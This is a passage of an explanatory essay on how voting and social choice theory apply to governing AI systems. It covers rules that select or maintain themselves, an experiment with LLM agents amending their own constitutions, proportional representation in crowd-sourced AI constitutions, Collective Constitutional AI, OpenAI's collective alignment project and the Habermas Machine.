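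Mishra's example of three chatbot behaviours shows how a voting rule can fail to select itself. Plurality voting selects behaviour 2 and a runoff selects behaviour 1. Since 55% of annotators prefer behaviour 1 to 2, they would choose the runoff in a plurality vote between the two rules. The runoff would in turn lose to a rule that follows one annotator who ranks behaviour 3 first, because 70% prefer behaviour 3 to 1. That rule is a dictatorship, and it does select itself, because the dictator already gets their first choice.

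Koray proves that this happens in general. A rule that treats all options alike and respects unanimous first choices selects itself in every case only if it is dictatorial. The proof shows that such a rule must satisfy the Pareto and independence conditions of Arrow's theorem. *Self-selective social choice functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2008) introduces a constitution that first excludes inefficient choices. This allows a rule that picks whichever efficient option a particular voter likes least, which is little better than dictatorship because one voter's preferences still decide among the efficient options.

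The test is too demanding for most practical purposes. A constitution has to survive the amendments its own members would pass, not win against every conceivable rival for every set of preferences. Barbera and Jackson's definition is closer to this requirement.

### When members can give themselves unequal votes

Barbera and Jackson consider only rules that give everyone an equal vote. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) drops this restriction, and its results are much less favourable to democracy.

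In this model, voter i values a rule f by the probability that its yes-or-no decision matches i's own vote:

uᵢ(f) = P(f(v) = vᵢ),

where v is the list of everyone's votes on a future proposal. A rule is self-maintaining if the members, voting under that rule, would never replace it with another. Gafni proves that only dictatorship is self-maintaining under these assumptions:

1. More yes votes never defeat a proposal, and the group follows unanimous votes.
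2. Members expect each future vote to be like an independent coin toss.
3. Members who are indifferent between two rules may vote either way.
4. Members consider only the next change of rule and not what it might lead to.
5. The current rule also decides whether to replace itself.

Suppose Ana, Boris and Chen decide by simple majority, so each gets their way 75% of the time. Someone proposes letting either Ana or Boris pass a proposal alone. Ana would then get her way whenever she votes yes and whenever she and Boris both vote no, which is again 75% of the time. The same is true of Boris, so both are indifferent and might vote for the change. If they do, Ana can pass any proposal by herself, including one that makes her the only voter.

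Larger groups can shrink without any ties. On a panel of 101, each member gets their way 54.0% of the time. If 51 members exclude the other 50, this rises to 55.6% for those who stay. A majority of 26 can then exclude the other 25, and later majorities can cut the panel to 14, 8, 5 and then 3. The remaining members get their way more often each time, up to 75% for the last three.

Gafni also considers other assumptions about beliefs and ties:

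| What the rule must survive | Indifferent members may vote for change | Indifferent members keep the current rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least one belief that all members share | Every rule under which a group and everyone outside it cannot both have enough votes to pass a proposal | Every rule |
| Every belief that all members could share | No rule | Dictatorship, a majority of three fixed members, or one member with a veto who needs a partner |
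| The belief that votes are independent coin tosses | Only dictatorship | At least the three kinds of rule in the cell above |

Even dictatorship fails the strictest test, because a dictator who expects everyone to agree on every future proposal would lose nothing by sharing power and so might share it. Gafni compares such a dictator to the Roman emperor Diocletian, who abdicated voluntarily.

The three kinds of rule in the right-hand column persist because they have no winning group larger than two. If two members always win when they agree, another rule can help one of them only when they disagree, and only at the other's expense, so they will never both want to change the rule.

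More rules are stable when members consider where a change might lead. With five members, there are 1,683 possible rules based on weighted votes. If indifferent members keep the current rule, 80 of these are self-maintaining, and another 86 become stable if members look ahead. Under one of those 86, a proposal passes with the votes of a chair and any two others, or of all four others without the chair. The chair gets their way 81% of the time and each of the others 62.5%.

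Simple majority among all five is still unstable. By excluding the other two, three members can each raise their chance of getting their way from about 69% to 75%. Their new rule is itself stable, so they have no reason to hold back even when they consider later rule changes.

**Equal votes.** If the constitution guarantees equal votes and members cannot amend that guarantee, simple majority, rather than dictatorship, is the only self-maintaining rule when the number of members is odd, votes are independent, and indifferent members vote to keep the status quo. But if members expect particular patterns of votes, a majority may still prefer a higher threshold.

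Gafni confirms that a separate amendment rule requiring unanimity protects simple majority in groups with an odd number of members, even when the alternatives include unequal votes. This holds whatever belief the members share. Whenever another rule would overturn a majority decision, more members lose than gain, so they can't all expect to benefit from changing the rule.

Requiring unanimity to change a rule does not always prevent the change. Suppose a board of nine needs seven votes for ordinary decisions. Its members belong to three equal camps and expect exactly two camps to support each future proposal, with each pair equally likely. Every proposal would fail with six votes, and each camp would get its way only a third of the time. If six votes were enough, each would get its way two thirds of the time, so all nine members would vote to lower the threshold.

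Gafni is sceptical of separate amendment rules for another reason. A majority that controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers may be able to make the higher rule meaningless without amending it. For example, a majority on an AI board might be unable to change the threshold for releasing a model but able to appoint the people who decide what counts as a release.

**Accuracy and private gain.** In an extension of the model, members also benefit when the group makes correct decisions. This favours larger groups, while dividing resources among fewer people favours smaller ones. If each member is right 60% of the time and private gain has a weight of 60%, a dictatorship, a small oligarchy and a committee of 217 are all stable. At a weight of 90%, the large committee is no longer stable.

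Greater accuracy also makes small groups more stable, because people who are nearly always right gain little from consulting others. Gafni points out that if AI helps individuals make better decisions, a much smaller elite could become stable. This is a good reason not to make accuracy the only argument for broad participation.

### Which assumptions fit an AI governing body

The model is most relevant to a small body that can rewrite all of its own rules, such as a company's oversight board or a project run by several states. For example, if the US held two thirds of the votes under MacAskill's draft treaty, it could amend the treaty alone. It would then be a dictator in Gafni's sense, and the other members could not vote to change this. The results for equal votes are more relevant to a citizens' panel created by statute, because its members can't vote to exclude half of the panel.

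The coin-toss assumption is unrealistic for either kind of body. Companies that sell AI systems are likely to vote together on many questions, and so are states that depend on the same supplier. A designer who does not know how members will vote should therefore look for rules that survive under many beliefs about how they will.

Voters in Gafni's model also cannot leave. In an international project, an excluded ally could withdraw its researchers or stop supplying chips, and the remaining members would have to take that loss into account. This makes excluding a member less attractive than it is in the model, but only if the others need that member. A member of the public who loses a seat on an oversight board has no such leverage.

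### AI agents that amend their own constitution

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared rules that AI agents adopted by vote with rules that a search program found for them. Each simulation had six agents, all running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, in one of three settings:

- Gridworld: two teams gather resources for building projects, and agents can attack or steal from each other.
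- Public goods: each agent receives ten tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a multiplier, normally 1.5, and the agents divide it equally. They can also pay to reduce another agent's wealth.
- Trading: agents exchange resources to reach private goals.

Every ten turns, an overseer removed the agent that had contributed least, had the least wealth or had made the least progress, depending on the setting.

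In the control condition, the agents had no constitution. In the deliberation condition, they started with a blank one, and every ten turns each agent could propose up to two amendments. The agents voted without debating, and an amendment passed if it got more yes than no votes. In the evolution condition, a language model wrote and revised constitutions over 30 rounds of search, keeping those that scored well in simulations. The agents had to use the resulting constitution and could not change it.

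The score was 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict. With the overseer removing agents, it could not exceed about 0.6. These are the averages over ten runs:

| Setting | No constitution | Amended by vote | Found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The searched constitutions did best in gridworld and public goods, while the differences in trading were not statistically significant. Niranjani and colleagues then changed the multiplier in a second set of public-goods runs and kept the same searched constitution:

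| Multiplier | No constitution | Amended by vote | Found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

With a multiplier of 0.75, every token in the pool loses a quarter of its value, so the agents would do better to keep their tokens. In the constitution found by search, the rule was still to contribute all ten, and its score went from the best to the worst. The voting agents could see the new multiplier and write rules to suit it.

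The searched constitution for public goods also included an instruction to pay one token to punish anyone who contributed fewer than ten. No group of voting agents adopted such a rule in 30 runs. Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the performance gap to the absence of this rule, and suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. Their data only weakly support this explanation, because the public-goods runs recorded no spending on punishment under any constitution. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make agents contribute, or they may have just followed the instruction to contribute ten tokens.

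A difference in enforcement may matter more. In 29 of the 30 runs, the voting agents adopted penalties such as a cut in a low contributor's share, but the simulation never applied them. The search program had an advantage because it tested its rules in simulations and could discard those that had no effect.

The experiment's clearest result is that a constitution designed for one set of incentives can become harmful when those incentives change. Developers could run the search again, but someone would first have to notice the change and have the authority to replace the old constitution. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with a constitution found by search and letting the agents amend it, but they have not yet tested this. The experiment used one model and small groups, and it did not test whether agents would entrench themselves, because they could not amend the voting rule.

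### Correcting errors without inviting capture

An amendment rule has to let a group correct its mistakes without letting an interested party take control. Suppose a board of nine has discovered that its safety test misses a new kind of risk, and each member supports correcting the test with probability 85%. On another occasion, a company that controls four of the nine seats proposes to weaken the board's powers, and each of the other five members supports this with probability 20%. If members decide independently, the chances that each amendment passes are:

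| Votes needed out of 9 | Correcting the test | Weakening the board |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 67% |
| 6 | 97% | 26% |
| 7 | 86% | 6% |
| 8 | 60% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 23% | 0.03% |

Even with a threshold of seven votes, a company that can try again every month has about a 50% chance of succeeding within a year. A constitution can limit repeated attempts or require a second vote some months later. If the two votes are independent, a threshold of six in each lets the correction pass 93% of the time and the company's proposal 7%. This protects the board about as well as a single vote with a threshold of seven, and makes the correction more likely to pass. However, members who have been persuaded once will probably vote the same way again, so the real protection would be weaker.

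Delay also does more harm when AI changes quickly. A test written for one generation of models may be out of date before the second vote. The board could therefore use different procedures for different rules. Technical limits and test methods need frequent revision, so a simple majority could change them. New models rarely make rules about who votes, how many votes each member has and how to amend the constitution outdated, so changing those rules can require a higher threshold and a waiting period.

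A majority could still abuse this division by weakening a safety test until it excluded nothing. One solution is to let a simple majority tighten a technical limit immediately but require seven votes to loosen it. Mistaken restrictions would then be harder to remove than to impose, so emergency restrictions could expire after 90 days unless seven members voted to keep them. The constitution would also have to stop a simple majority from adopting the same restriction again each time it expired.

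## Writing an AI constitution from many people's votes

Organisers can start writing an AI constitution by inviting thousands of people to propose principles and vote on each other's proposals. This produces far more principles than a usable constitution can hold, so the organisers need a rule for choosing a short list that represents the voters.

The simplest rule is to take the principles with the most approvals. Suppose 100 people vote on ten principles for a medical chatbot, and the constitution has room for five. Sixty people want direct answers and approve five principles, such as "Give advice tailored to the user." The other 40 want caution and approve the other five, such as "Send people with symptoms to a doctor." The first five principles win with 60 approvals each, so the constitution includes nothing that the 40 cautious voters approved.

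### Justified representation

If 100 voters share five places equally, there is one place for every 20 of them. Justified representation, an axiom that Haris Aziz and colleagues published in 2017, builds on this idea. With n voters and k places, whenever at least n/k voters all approve the same principle, at least one of them must approve something on the list. The 40 cautious voters are twice the 20 required, and they approve the same principles, so a list of five direct principles, none of which they approve, violates the axiom.

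Swapping one direct principle for a cautious one is enough to satisfy the axiom. A list with one direct principle and four cautious ones also satisfies it, even though 60% of the voters then get only a fifth of the places. The axiom doesn't guarantee a place to a group of 19. It also doesn't guarantee one to 40 people who all reject the majority's principles but split into four groups of ten, each supporting a different principle.

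Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose a stricter version called balanced justified representation. It requires a way of assigning every voter to one principle on the list, with the same number of voters for each principle (give or take one). Let uᵢ(a) be voter i's rating of principle a, and let ω(i) be the principle assigned to voter i. There must be no principle a, level θ and group S of at least n/k voters for which

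uᵢ(a) ≥ θ and uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

In the example, each principle on the list is assigned 20 voters. If the list has four direct principles and one cautious one, 20 cautious voters are assigned to a direct principle, which is just enough voters to claim a place for another cautious one. If it has two direct principles and three cautious ones, 20 direct voters are assigned to a cautious principle and can likewise claim a place for another direct one. Only a list with three direct and two cautious principles passes.

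This version suits a summary of public opinion better than a constitution. Suppose two voters are choosing two principles. Each voter has a favourite, which they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate two compromise principles 2. Balanced justified representation requires choosing the two favourites. Fish and colleagues want this result because their list is meant to capture each person's view as exactly as possible. But a chatbot has to follow every principle on its list, and the two compromises might serve both voters better than two conflicting principles.

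### Generative social choice

Voters can only approve principles that somebody has proposed. Fish and colleagues' approach, generative social choice, uses a language model to write new ones. An algorithm puts two kinds of query to the model:

- A discriminative query names a voter and a statement, and asks how highly that voter would rate the statement. The model bases its prediction on what the voter has written.
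- A generative query names a group of voters and a number r, and asks for the statement whose r-th highest rating within the group is as high as possible. In effect, it looks for the statement that would best satisfy some r members of the group.

With 100 voters and five places, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Use a generative query with r = 20 to get a statement that would best satisfy some 20 of the remaining voters, and add it to the list.
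2. Use discriminative queries to find the 20 remaining voters who rate this statement highest.
3. Assign those 20 to the statement, remove them, and repeat until the list has five statements.

In the two-camp example, each round removes 20 people from one camp, so the list always ends up with three direct statements and two cautious ones.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies balanced justified representation. Suppose it did not, so that 20 people all rated some statement at θ or higher but each was assigned one they rated below θ. All 20 were still present at the start of the round in which the first of them was removed, so the statement they shared had at least 20 ratings of θ or higher. The generative query returns the statement with the highest 20th rating, so the one it returned in that round must also have had at least 20 such ratings. The algorithm assigned that statement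 to the 20 people who rated it highest and removed them, so the first of the group to be removed had rated it at θ or higher. This contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group was assigned a statement they rated below θ.

The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including those no voter thought of. But it assumes that the language model answers both kinds of query perfectly. It also assumes the model can take everyone's opinions into account at once, which becomes impossible when thousands of people take part. If each generative query could cover only 16 of the 100 voters, no algorithm could guarantee even ordinary justified representation, however many queries it made.

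Fish and colleagues show that random samples of voters are enough if opinions have some structure. They measure this structure by the size of the largest group of people in which every subset could have a statement that its members all like more than anyone else in the group does. If opinions vary along three dimensions and people prefer statements close to their own position, that number is 4. The sample needed for each query depends on this number and not on the size of the population, so the method could in principle work for a whole country. However, the sample size in their proof grows slightly faster than k⁴, where k is the number of places, so doubling k multiplies the sample size by more than 16.

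Organisers can also check the language model's work by having people vote on the generated statements together with some that participants wrote. If the votes reveal a violation, they can run the process again or choose a list from the statements people voted on. The model's errors then cannot make the result less representative than that of a conventional vote.

### Tests of generative social choice

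In their first pilot, in November 2023, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. GPT-4 answered the queries, and the algorithm produced five statements. Another 100 people rated these statements, and 75 said one statement captured their view "perfectly", while 18 said "mostly".

Four of the five statements were about privacy and control over personal data, and the fifth was about false information. The axiom requires roughly this much repetition, because 72 of the 100 people in the first group had mentioned privacy or user control, which would entitle them to between three and four of the five places. In a constitution, though, three extra versions of one rule would waste space. The high ratings are also weak evidence that the algorithm works well, since most people would probably agree with any statement in favour of privacy.

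A second pilot, in August 2024, dealt with abortion, on which Americans disagree much more. Again 100 people supplied opinions and another 100 rated the resulting statements. This time 84 of the raters felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, the top two levels of a seven-point scale.

Fish and colleagues also used the abortion data to test GPT-4o's predictions on 500 ratings it had not been given. The average error was 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When someone had rated two statements differently, the model predicted the right order 87.4% of the time. It was worse at generative queries, because it was poor at picking out people who could agree with each other. A clustering program therefore chose the groups, and the language model only wrote a statement for each.

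*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total words. If 80 people share 160 words, each controls two, so ten people can together claim a 20-word statement. The algorithm can represent a large group with a long statement and a small group with a short one.

They also prove a guarantee that allows for mistakes by the language model. Suppose its predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β points, and the statements it generates can fall short by up to δ points. Suppose it also finds statements with only a fraction γ of the possible supporters, and searches only a fraction μ of the permitted length. The guarantee then covers only groups at least 1/(γμ) times the normal size, and their members may end up 2β + δ points worse off than the exact guarantee allows. With γ = μ = 0.8 and β = δ = 1, a group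 has to be 1.56 times as large and its members may lose three points. That is a large loss on a six-point scale, but violations in their simulations were much smaller than the worst case.

Boehmer and colleagues tested their program, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with several alternatives, including a single request to GPT-4o for a proportional summary, with or without the people's texts. The table gives the average rating from 1 to 6 and, in brackets, the share of 100 test statements that revealed a violation of the axiom.

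| Texts | PROSE | One request, with the texts | One request, without the texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 3.42 (19%) | 2.76 (65%) | 2.58 (68%) |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings only | 3.87 (14%) | 3.10 (36%) | 2.77 (41%) |
| Obesity | 3.39 (10%) | 2.75 (39%) | 3.15 (19%) |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 (5%) | 3.06 (13%) | 2.54 (32%) |

PROSE scored highest in every row, but the ratings came from GPT-4o, using a different prompt from PROSE's, rather than from the people who wrote the texts. The obesity result is a reason for caution because a request that included none of the reviews scored almost as well as PROSE, and the difference was not statistically significant. A language model can rate a plausible summary of general opinion as representative even if nobody's opinion went into it.

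### Collective Constitutional AI

Generative social choice has produced lists of statements, but nobody trained a model on them in these tests. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on publicly sourced principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that they recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

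The participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people submit statements and vote on each other's. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per participant. The organisers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.

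Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and scored each statement s by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s),

where each factor is the estimated share of that group that agrees with the statement. If there are more groups, the formula has more factors. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other scores 0.57, while one with 80% in both scores 0.64.

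*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) calls the idea behind such scores the bridging hypothesis, which holds that a statement is representative if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it. If the two groups are the direct and cautious camps from the example, each of the ten principles scores zero because one camp rejects it completely. Unlike justified representation, the formula would keep only principles that both camps accept. This suits a model that everyone has to share, but it leaves the most disputed questions out of the constitution, so the developer or the model has to settle them.

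The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The last statement to qualify scored 0.723, so the length of Anthropic's document in effect set the voting threshold. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to qualify. If one group was unanimous, the other still had to reach 72.3%, so either group, however small, had something close to a veto.

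*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern. This understates how much support a principle needed, but it is a fair criticism when a minority does not form a group of its own. In the earlier messaging example, 79 people want an AI system to report private messages and 21 do not. If the software puts the 21 in a group of 50, that group's support is 58%, so the proposal scores 0.58 and fails. If it puts them in a group of 80 and everyone votes the same way, that group's support is 74%, so the proposal scores 0.74 and passes.

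The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four. Random error could also have determined whether statements near the threshold passed. The 275 statements received an average of at most 139 votes each, or about 70 per group. At 85% support, the margin of error for a group of that size is about eight percentage points.

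After the vote, the organisers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." About half of the concepts in the resulting public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it tended to describe good behaviour where Anthropic's described bad behaviour.

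The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed almost identically on a test of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a social bias test. Hired raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, but judged the standard model slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons.

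The two models also differed in how they handled controversial questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model declined to answer. But on political opinion questions, the public model declined more often, and its answers matched the views of every US political group slightly less well. Because there was only one training run for each constitution, it is hard to know how much of any small difference came from the principles rather than chance.

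### OpenAI's collective alignment

For its collective alignment project of August 2025, OpenAI asked people to judge answers instead of principles. About 1,000 participants in 19 countries, a third of them in the US, each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. All participants had to be able to read English.

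OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% average could mean that everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings, or that a fifth of the people disagreed with nearly all of them. In the second case, justified representation would entitle those people to one of five places, provided they agreed with each other.

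OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, a language model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the automated rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed points that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, the researcher's method is harder to extend to more people.

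The final step had no voting threshold. OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. Changes to the highest-ranking rules in the Model Spec were less likely to succeed, but OpenAI did not specify how much public support would be enough. It also did not ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals.

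One of the changes that OpenAI adopted concerned political content, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025). LLMBase, an AI news site, reports that OpenAI did not adopt proposals to allow erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences. Participants were not in a position to weigh OpenAI's reasons. Someone who ranks four answers to a single prompt has no reason to consider what would happen if a political campaign used the same permission to send millions of personalised messages. Participants could have considered this if OpenAI had asked them to vote on the proposed rules and shown them the arguments on each side.

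The project followed pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes these studies as a step towards much broader public input, and they informed some changes to the Model Spec. In its more recent account of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is still investing in such methods.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in *Science* in 2024, looks for a single statement that a whole group can endorse. Members of a small group write their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the rankings.

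The Schulze method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise compares chains of majorities. A chain is only as strong as its smallest majority. One draft ranks above another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain back. Suppose five people rank four drafts:

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | B, C, D, A |
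| 1 | C, D, A, B |
| 1 | D, A, B, C |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each by four votes to one, but D beats A by three to two. The chain from A through B and C to D has a strength of 4, and the only chain back from D to A has a strength of 3, so A ranks above D. A ranks above B and C for the same reason, so it wins. The method in effect ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle.

Comparing the two approaches, Fish and colleagues note that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. This is a good result for a tool that helps people find common ground, but it does not show that the statements represent minorities. When a group of five can choose only one statement, there is no second statement to represent two members who disagree with the other three.

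Predicting people's rankings adds another source of error. Suppose a model predicts which of two drafts each of five people prefers, and is right 87.4% of the time, as in Fish and colleagues' abortion data. If its errors are independent, it will reverse a true three-to-two majority about 26% of the time. Having the members rank the leading drafts themselves guards against this, and the experiments collected such rankings. Revel and Pénigaud recommend using AI-written collective statements to help people explore their views, and warn against treating the statements as binding decisions.

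### From the vote to the model's behaviour

A perfectly representative vote does not guarantee a representative chatbot, because several steps separate the two, starting with moderation. Collective Constitutional AI removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because its model had no means of reporting anything. Moderators could use the same power to remove a minority's principles before anyone votes on them. The final list could still satisfy justified representation, because the axiom would apply only to the remaining statements.

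Merging two principles can produce one that few people support. If 60% of voters approve each of two principles, as few as 20% may approve both. Rewording a principle can also change what it requires. Suppose voters agree that an AI should never sexually harass users, and an editor rewords this as an instruction to choose the less harassing of two responses. If both responses are harassing, a model following the instruction will still choose one of them.

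**Training.** In constitutional AI, a language model takes the place of human annotators and uses the principles to choose between pairs of answers. The organisers gave every principle the same weight, although they acknowledge that some probably mattered more to people than others. Principles with the same weight can still differ in influence, because one about clear language is relevant to almost every answer and one about disability is relevant to far fewer. A minority could therefore hold two of the five places in a constitution and still affect hardly any answers. The training also combines all the comparisons into one set of scores, which has the problems of Borda aggregation described earlier.

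**Conflicts between principles.** Participants in Collective Constitutional AI voted on each principle separately, and the researchers left any trade-offs to the model. In the example with the two camps, a proportional list would include both "Give advice tailored to the user" and "Send people with symptoms to a doctor." When a user describes chest pain, the chatbot may not be able to follow both fully. If it always prioritizes the first, the 40 cautious voters' principle is in the constitution but doesn't affect the answer.

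Asking people to vote on every conflict would be a huge task. With 95 ideas there are 4,465 pairs, so the experiment's 38,252 votes would have provided fewer than nine per pair. Organisers could instead ask about a few common conflicts, or have people judge specific cases. Cases reveal disagreements that general principles hide, but the organisers would have to choose them, as OpenAI chose its prompts.

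The researchers had no direct measure of how well their model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. Hired workers, not the voters, compared the two models, so the experiment does not show whether the voters preferred the model trained on their principles.

A better test would show voters the finished model's answers. Suppose the two camps disagree about 100 medical questions, and the chatbot gives the direct camp's preferred answer to 95 of them. Its answers then favour that camp 19 to one, even if the constitution divides its places between the camps three to two.

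## Questions the mathematics cannot settle

A tester can count how often a chatbot sides with each camp of voters. The count doesn't show whether the losing camp deserved more, or whether these were the right people to ask. It helps to separate three kinds of question about democratic AI governance:

- Theorems answer some questions once people agree on their aims. For example, if nobody should gain by exaggerating in a vote on a chatbot's maximum error rate, the median works for single-peaked preferences and the mean does not.
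- Data can answer others, such as how often AI models that judge the same system make the same mistake.
- People have to decide the rest before anyone can write the model. The function f(P₁, …, Pₙ) is undefined until someone chooses the n voters, for example by deciding whether a US chatbot's users abroad are among them.

Someone has to decide which options go on the ballot, whether ballots should record people's current opinions or the ones they reach after discussion, and whether all ballots should count equally. A calculation can show how much each decision affects the result, but not which decision is right.

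### Who is entitled to vote

Suppose a company offers a medical chatbot in two countries. Country A has 60 million voters, and 60% of them want the chatbot to give tailored advice. Country B has 90 million voters, and 40% of them want this. If only A votes, the proposal passes with 60%. If both countries vote together, it fails with 48%, because the 36 million supporters in each country add up to 72 million of the 150 million voters.

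The two countries can't settle this by voting on who should vote, since they would first need an electorate for that vote. The same regress arises when a group votes on its voting rule. Political theorists call the question of who should vote the "boundary problem", and they have proposed two main principles for solving it.

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This fits AI well, because a model released in one country can do harm in another. But who is affected depends on which options the voters consider and which one they choose. The philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle therefore has to cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

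Under the all-subjected principle, only the people a decision binds should have a say. This produces more manageable electorates, such as the citizens of a country voting on its laws. But a law on releasing AI models binds the developers, so on a literal reading the electorate would be AI companies. A broader reading could include users, who have to live with whatever the developer allows the chatbot to do, but it would still leave out a patient abroad whose hospital is attacked by criminals using the model.

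Future people can't vote under either principle, though today's decisions may affect them more than anyone. About 130 million people are born each year, so roughly as many people will be born in the next 65 years as are alive now. If trustees voted on behalf of future people in proportion to their numbers, they could outvote the living, and whoever appointed the trustees would control the result. The trustees would also have to guess what future people will want, which may depend on the AI systems they grow up with. A more modest protection is to give rules an expiry date so the next electorate can decide again, but this doesn't help with irreversible decisions such as publishing a model's weights.

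### Who sets the agenda

A chair can exploit a Condorcet cycle by choosing the order of the votes. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when policies cover several issues and no policy beats all the others, a chair can usually lead voters from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes. This assumes that voters always vote honestly for the policy closer to their ideal.

Agenda control doesn't require a cycle, though. The five groups that voted on the university chatbot's error rate favoured limits of 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 8%. Suppose the chatbot stays off until they approve a limit, that they regard keeping it off as equivalent to a limit of 0%, and that each group prefers whichever limit is closer to its favourite. If anyone can propose a limit, 3% beats every alternative. But if only the developer can propose one, and the groups can only accept or reject it, the developer can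 get 5.9% approved. The group that favours 3% votes yes because 5.9% is 2.9 points from its favourite, while 0% is 3 points away. The two more permissive groups also vote yes.

If the status quo were a limit of 2%, nothing above 4% could pass. A status quo that most voters dislike therefore gives the proposer more power, as Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal pointed out in 1978. Public consultations can have the same problem when a company writes the questions and would otherwise decide alone.

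A constitution could let any 5% of voters force a vote on their own proposal, or have a panel chosen by lot set the agenda. These rules spread control of the agenda more widely, but somebody still has to set the 5% threshold or write the panel's instructions.

### Current opinions or considered ones

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of US adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently. If these answers were votes on a proposal that needed two thirds to pass, the wording could decide the result. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) points out that polls indicate only broadly how people might judge specific proposals.

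Revel and Pénigaud describe ordinary polls as collections of ready-made opinions that people have not had to justify to anyone. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer the same questions before and after learning about an issue and discussing it in small groups. The final answers are an estimate of what the public would think if everyone had this opportunity.

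Deliberation can also make preferences easier to combine into a collective decision. Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that people's preferences tended to become closer to single-peaked after deliberative polls, especially on issues that had received little public attention. This shift makes majority cycles less likely.

Suppose 60% of the public want to ban AI companions for teenagers, while 60% of a panel oppose the ban after a weekend of discussion. The panel may be better informed, or the organisers' choice of speakers may have swayed it. Even if it is better informed, people who weren't there haven't heard the reasons that changed its members' minds. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that a binding panel would require everyone else to defer blindly to its members. Ballots alone can't settle which 60% should count, and Revel and Pénigaud argue that no collective will exists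 independently of the procedures used to represent it.

In the August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore proposes starting with the faster method and adding deliberation later. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. People would then revise the draft in online discussions, followed by national citizens' assemblies and a global one that could replace the text. This order is sensible if time is short, but the first draft would set much of the agenda for the later discussions and assemblies.

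The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on temporary panels more generally. It recommends instead studying lasting democratic publics and how AI might change them.

### Whether larger stakes should count for more

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users have a rare illness and depend on its advice, while the other 900 rarely ask it about health. If each patient has ten times the stake of each other user and votes count in proportion to stakes, as in Farzulla's consent formula, the patients hold 1,000 of the 1,900 weighted votes and can decide alone.

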